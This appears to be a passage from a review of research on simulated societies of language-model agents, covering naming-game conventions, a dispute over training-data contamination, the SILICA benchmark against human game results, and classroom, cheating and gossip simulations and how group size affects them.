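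The modules that helped each directed the model's attention to one thing that mattered in that situation, such as how the other player had behaved, what a choice would earn or whether the last click had worked. General questions about feelings did not help. A pupil agent may therefore benefit more from a few well-chosen questions than from a complete model of the mind. It could be asked, for example, whether the teacher accepted its last answer or whether a classmate has just said the same thing. Recordings of real lessons could show which of these things affect what pupils do.

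## Do group patterns arise from interaction?

Simulated pupils can begin to behave alike without having developed a norm as a class. In CGMI, for instance, the pupils without personalities often began with "I'm excited". They may have copied one another, but one model wrote all their lines, so it may have produced the phrase for each pupil separately, because of either something in the instructions or the many keen pupils in its training text. One could check by asking each pupil the same question without showing it what the others had said. If the phrase is just as common, interaction didn't cause it.

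Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose three tests of whether a group of agents has a norm:

1. The agents become more alike.
2. The pattern disappears if they can no longer reward or punish each other, unless they did so earlier and the habit has stuck.
3. Repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different patterns, as countries have settled on different sides of the road.

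Animals that all drink at the only water source in a dry landscape fail the second test. Trading firms that compete to be fastest pass the second test but fail the third, because they always end up trading as fast as the technology allows.

### The dispute over the naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its own last five rounds, and the prompt mentioned one partner but no wider group. With all four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole group ended up using a single letter.

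The winning letter varied between runs, but some letters won more often than others, even when single agents had no measurable preference at the start. In a version with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in its first round, which is indistinguishable from chance, but 56.3 per cent of the time in its third. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. This preference appears only once agents have a history, so testing a new agent would not reveal it.

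Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the program makes agents keep only the matched word after a success, so another match on that word is more likely by design. Their main objection is contamination, meaning that the agents may be reproducing what their training data contained about such games. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the game resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful choice was best, and many also predicted that everyone would converge. The transcripts would look the same whether the agents converged through interaction or reproduced their training data. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a completely new game, but researchers would also have to show how people play it. They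 also mention examining a model's internal workings, or measuring how predictable it finds the prompt, but leave open whether either would help.

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues defend the update rule as standard in naming games, and argue that knowing the game doesn't tell an agent which letter will win. They also asked the models whether they were facing one player or a population, and every answer was one player. The models said that the best strategy in that case is to keep using the first letter that works. But suppose Ana and Ben agree on Q while Chloe and Dev agree on M. If all four keep their letters, Ana and Chloe will fail whenever they meet, and the group will never agree. In the two-letter game, however, Llama 3.1 agents switched letters after 97 per cent of first-round failures. A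 few agents who always used a different letter could also overturn an established one, which is hard to explain if the others were following a script of keeping the winning letter.

The reply is convincing against the idea that the agents replay a remembered outcome, but less so against the weaker claim that they learned a sensible rule in training, such as keeping a word that works and switching when it fails. Simple programs that follow such rules also reach agreement. If the agents learned such a rule, the convention does arise from interaction, but it reveals little about their social tendencies because, as Anagnou and Salge point out, the experimenters gave them the reason to agree.

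Flint Ashery and colleagues also do not present the agents as stand-ins for people. In human experiments, a committed minority of about 25 per cent can overturn a convention. Among the agents, the minority needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the convention.

The outcome also depends on the number of agents. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63 per cent in the smallest of four groups to 100 per cent in the largest. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words,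 every run ended on the same word. By the third test above, a convention can therefore be a norm in a small group but not in a large one, where the model's bias determines the outcome.

### Agents that start like people and continue differently

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compares groups of agents with published human results. Its test, SILICA, has five parts: a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a common pool that players can pay into, a set of bargaining games, a game of guessing what number another player will choose, and the naming game. Bin Tareaf ran it 9,115 times on twelve open models, none larger than 32 billion parameters.

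For most averages, a model counts as matching people only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference between their averages lies entirely within a margin fixed in advance. For contributions to the common pool, the margin is 10 percentage points either way.

| Measure | People | Models that match |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the common pool, round 1 | 50% of what they have | 8 of 11 |
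| Contribution to the common pool, round 10 | 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 20–50% | 0 of 12 |
| Share offered when the other player can refuse | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Share given when the other player can't refuse | 28% | 0 of 12 |
| A naming convention forms | Always | 10 of 12 |
| Minority needed to overturn the convention | 21–25% | 0 of 7 |

The eight matches in the first row come from a round played before any agent has seen what the others do, so they aren't evidence about interaction. They show that a model on its own often picks a humanlike amount, and half is an obvious amount to pick.

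The agents and people diverge from the second round, when interaction begins. People's contributions fall over the ten rounds, partly because many people give less when others do. Of the eleven models, seven gave more by the end, three gave the same, and only Qwen3-32B gave less, but it started at 15 per cent, which is where people finish. In the same game, a simple program that bases its contribution on what others give cut its contribution from 48 to 7 per cent, which was much closer to people's behaviour than any of the language models came.

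In another version of the game, players can punish someone by giving up one point to take three from them. This option raised contributions in the human experiment that SILICA uses for comparison. Agents in four of the nine models that allow a comparison also reacted to each other, but the option lowered their final contributions, by up to 53 percentage points. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment.

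Some results depended on details that should make no difference. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma in the opposite order, Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less and Llama 3.1 40 points less. Only 8 of 71 changes of presentation had a significant effect, compared with 56 of 111 changes to the content, such as a selfish persona, but a researcher can't know beforehand which changes of presentation will matter. Large models have this problem too. Ye and colleagues found even larger effects in GPT-5.2 when they changed the format of a persona.

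### Separating memory from incentives

When the result a model remembers from an experiment is also the best move, we can't tell from its behavior whether it remembered the result or worked out the move. Bin Tareaf therefore changed the payoffs so that the remembered result was no longer the best move. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse offers below about a third. In Bin Tareaf's version, a player who refuses gets 40 points.

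| Offer | A player who repeats the human pattern | A player who follows the new payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 37 | Accepts | Refuses |
| 45 | Accepts | Accepts |

Only offers between about 30 and 40 points distinguish the two players. At first, the same model made and answered the offers, and seven of nine models never faced an offer in that range, so a simple refusal rate could not have distinguished the players. Bin Tareaf then gave every model a fixed schedule of nine offers from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each.

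Only a version of DeepSeek's R1, the one model trained to reason, refused nearly every offer below 40 and accepted the rest. Two models moved their limit in the right direction but not far enough, and two moved it the wrong way. Three had no clear limit, including Qwen3-8B, which accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Qwen3-32B had no limit in the ordinary game but had one in the changed game, where it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised human boundary.

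That is plausible, but a generous player might also accept 37 points if refusing leaves the other player with nothing. The human results in SILICA come from the ordinary games, so a model that follows the new payoffs perfectly isn't necessarily more humanlike. A clearer sign of memory comes from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating always earns the most points. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds, then defected in 32 per cent of the final rounds. In the ordinary game, a player may defect at the end because nobody can retaliate, but in this version defecting gains nothing.

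Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised each game, but their answers didn't predict how they played. Asking a model what game it is in, as Barrie and Törnberg did, therefore shows that contamination is possible but not that it causes the behaviour.

Hiding the purpose of an experiment does sometimes change the result. *The PIMMUR Principles* includes an ablation of the balance-theory experiment described earlier. Having the agents talk instead of read a list of who liked whom made almost no difference by itself. The share of balanced groups fell by 14 percentage points once the agents also had different backgrounds, and by 26 once they could no longer tell what the experiment was about. Misjudged relationships therefore probably explain little of the drop. A researcher who finds cliques in a simulated class should check whether they still form when the prompt no longer hints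 at them.

### The list of names

At first, SILICA's naming game seemed to support the sceptics. Six models reached a convention within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the program could detect one. In the five whose transcripts survived, the agents matched in each of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf concluded that the agents were retrieving an answer rather than negotiating one.

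But every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, and the program recorded the first name on the list whenever it couldn't read a reply. He then gave each agent its own shuffled list and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. Those five models still reached a convention, but needed 75 to 129 interactions. Seven of the eight models he tested this way converged in every run, and the eighth converged in two of three runs.

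He now thinks that the agents do negotiate, but that a shared preference for particular names makes it easy. The classic rule-based version of the game, whose agents have no such preference, takes about 2,076 interactions. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the letters for each agent in every round, so their result doesn't have this flaw. Bin Tareaf built SILICA to catch misleading details of this kind, but he thought of shuffling the list only after reading the transcripts.

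On SILICA's scale, only the formation of conventions counts as a robust finding, and no finding counts as transferable to people. The human results come mostly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, so a mismatch with them doesn't always mean that the agents behave unlike people in general.

Larger commercial models don't clearly behave more realistically. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, a small model, to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. All four of Anthropic's leading models in the comparison had rates between 69 and 71.5 per cent, which suggests that a developer's training choices strongly affect how cooperative a simulated society looks.

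### Cheating that needed another room

Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, used GPT-4o mini to simulate a professor and three students and see how rules on late homework affect cheating. Late work was accepted without penalty, lost 10 per cent a day, or was not accepted. The students faced either no extra pressure, a midterm exam, or both an exam and an especially hard assignment. The researchers ran each of the nine combinations five times.

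The researchers expected some cheating, based on what university teachers had told them, but no student suggested it in 45 runs. Everyone was in one room, so the professor heard everything. When the researchers added an office and a workroom that the professor never entered, students suggested cheating in at least 6 of 45 runs. They never did so under the lenient rule, and did so most often under the harsh rule with both kinds of pressure.

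The extra rooms probably affected how often cheating occurred, but the differences between the rules are much less certain. Most combinations that produced any cheating did so in one run out of five. If a combination had a 20 per cent chance of cheating in each run, five runs would still contain none about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

In the researchers' favour, nobody instructed the students to cheat, and the one-room version was a poor model of a university, where students can talk without their teacher listening. But the researchers changed the set-up because the behaviour they expected was missing, and stopped when it appeared. Someone who expected honest students could have stopped after the first 45 runs and reported, also with transcripts as evidence, that harsh deadlines don't lead to cheating.

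The same thing happened in their simulation of a car park. Shoppers with a child still usually returned their trolleys, so the researchers made the child five months old, and returns became less frequent. Sreedhar and colleagues acknowledge that if every simulation needs its own mechanism to produce a behaviour, simulations will only reflect what researchers already expect. They hope that private communication and clear stakes will prove useful in many settings. Researchers could test this by fixing the rooms and prompts first, then predicting something nobody has yet measured, such as how often students at a particular university share homework before and after a change in the late policy.

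Their experiments with a common pool are a better test of whether agents repeat published results from memory. Agents gave about 65 per cent of their money after reading phrases such as "we are family", and about 30 per cent after reading phrases such as "I want to profit". These phrases had affected people's generosity in an earlier experiment, but that experiment used a different game, and the researchers knew of no study that had tried them in this one. The agents were therefore probably not repeating a published result. But a model can connect "I want to profit" with keeping money without understanding people, so the prompt may still have produced the effect.

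### When the group grows

CGMI has five pupils and EduVerse six, while a real class may have thirty. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, offer a way to predict which group patterns will survive such a change. For a single route of influence, such as gossip, the effect in a group of size N is

E(N) = q(N) × Δ(N)

Here q is the share of decisions that the gossip reaches, and Δ is how much it changes a decision it reaches. With several routes, the total effect is the sum of their separate effects, adjusted for interactions between them.

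The first test of this used simple rule-based agents. Each victim of bad behaviour told four others, chosen at random. As the group grew from 10 to 1,000, the share of decisions with relevant gossip fell from 0.75 to 0.013, and the effect of gossip almost disappeared. When the same reports were posted on a public record, the share stayed near 0.93 and the effect held. The agents responded to a report in the same way throughout, so gossip lost its effect only because each report reached a smaller share of the group.

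The group size at which gossip fails should be proportional to the number of people who hear each report multiplied by how long they remember it. Results from a first test, in which agents could store only 20 reports, didn't fit this prediction. Results from a second test, with unlimited memory and a different measure of failure, fitted it almost exactly.

Wu and Xiao then had language models play a game in which agents decide whether to give money to a partner. With the main model, a report that the partner had once kept a donation stopped agents from giving, while the same report about someone else had no detectable effect. The effect had the same direction in five of six models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In a full simulation with one selfish agent, gossip led to ten punishments in a group of 8 but reached none of 945 decisions in a group of 64.

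Similarly, a pupil who complains about a classmate to four others reaches everyone else in a class of five, but only four of the other 29 in a class of thirty. A grudge that spreads through a small simulated class might go unnoticed in a real one. A teacher's public reprimand is more like the public record, because everyone hears it whatever the class size.

The wording of a report can also change the effect of group size. When agents read how many participants had reported a partner, changing the stated group size between 40, 200 and 1,000 made no detectable difference. When the report also gave the percentage, group size did matter. Model updates may add to the uncertainty, since the share of agents who gave without any information rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days, while the model name stayed the same. Wu and Xiao did not compare their agents with human groups, and one of the predictions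 they recorded in advance failed completely, so their method is better for choosing which group sizes to test than for replacing the test.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents running on GPT-5 mini and two open models, and found that the majority's influence stayed about the same or became slightly stronger as the group grew. When *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated an experiment on herd behaviour, the odds that an agent changed its answer were about 1.5 times as high when the prompt listed the others' choices as when the agent had to infer them from a discussion. A classroom simulation that shows every simulated pupil a complete record of its classmates' answers may therefore produce more agreement than a real lesson, where pupils miss some of what the others say.
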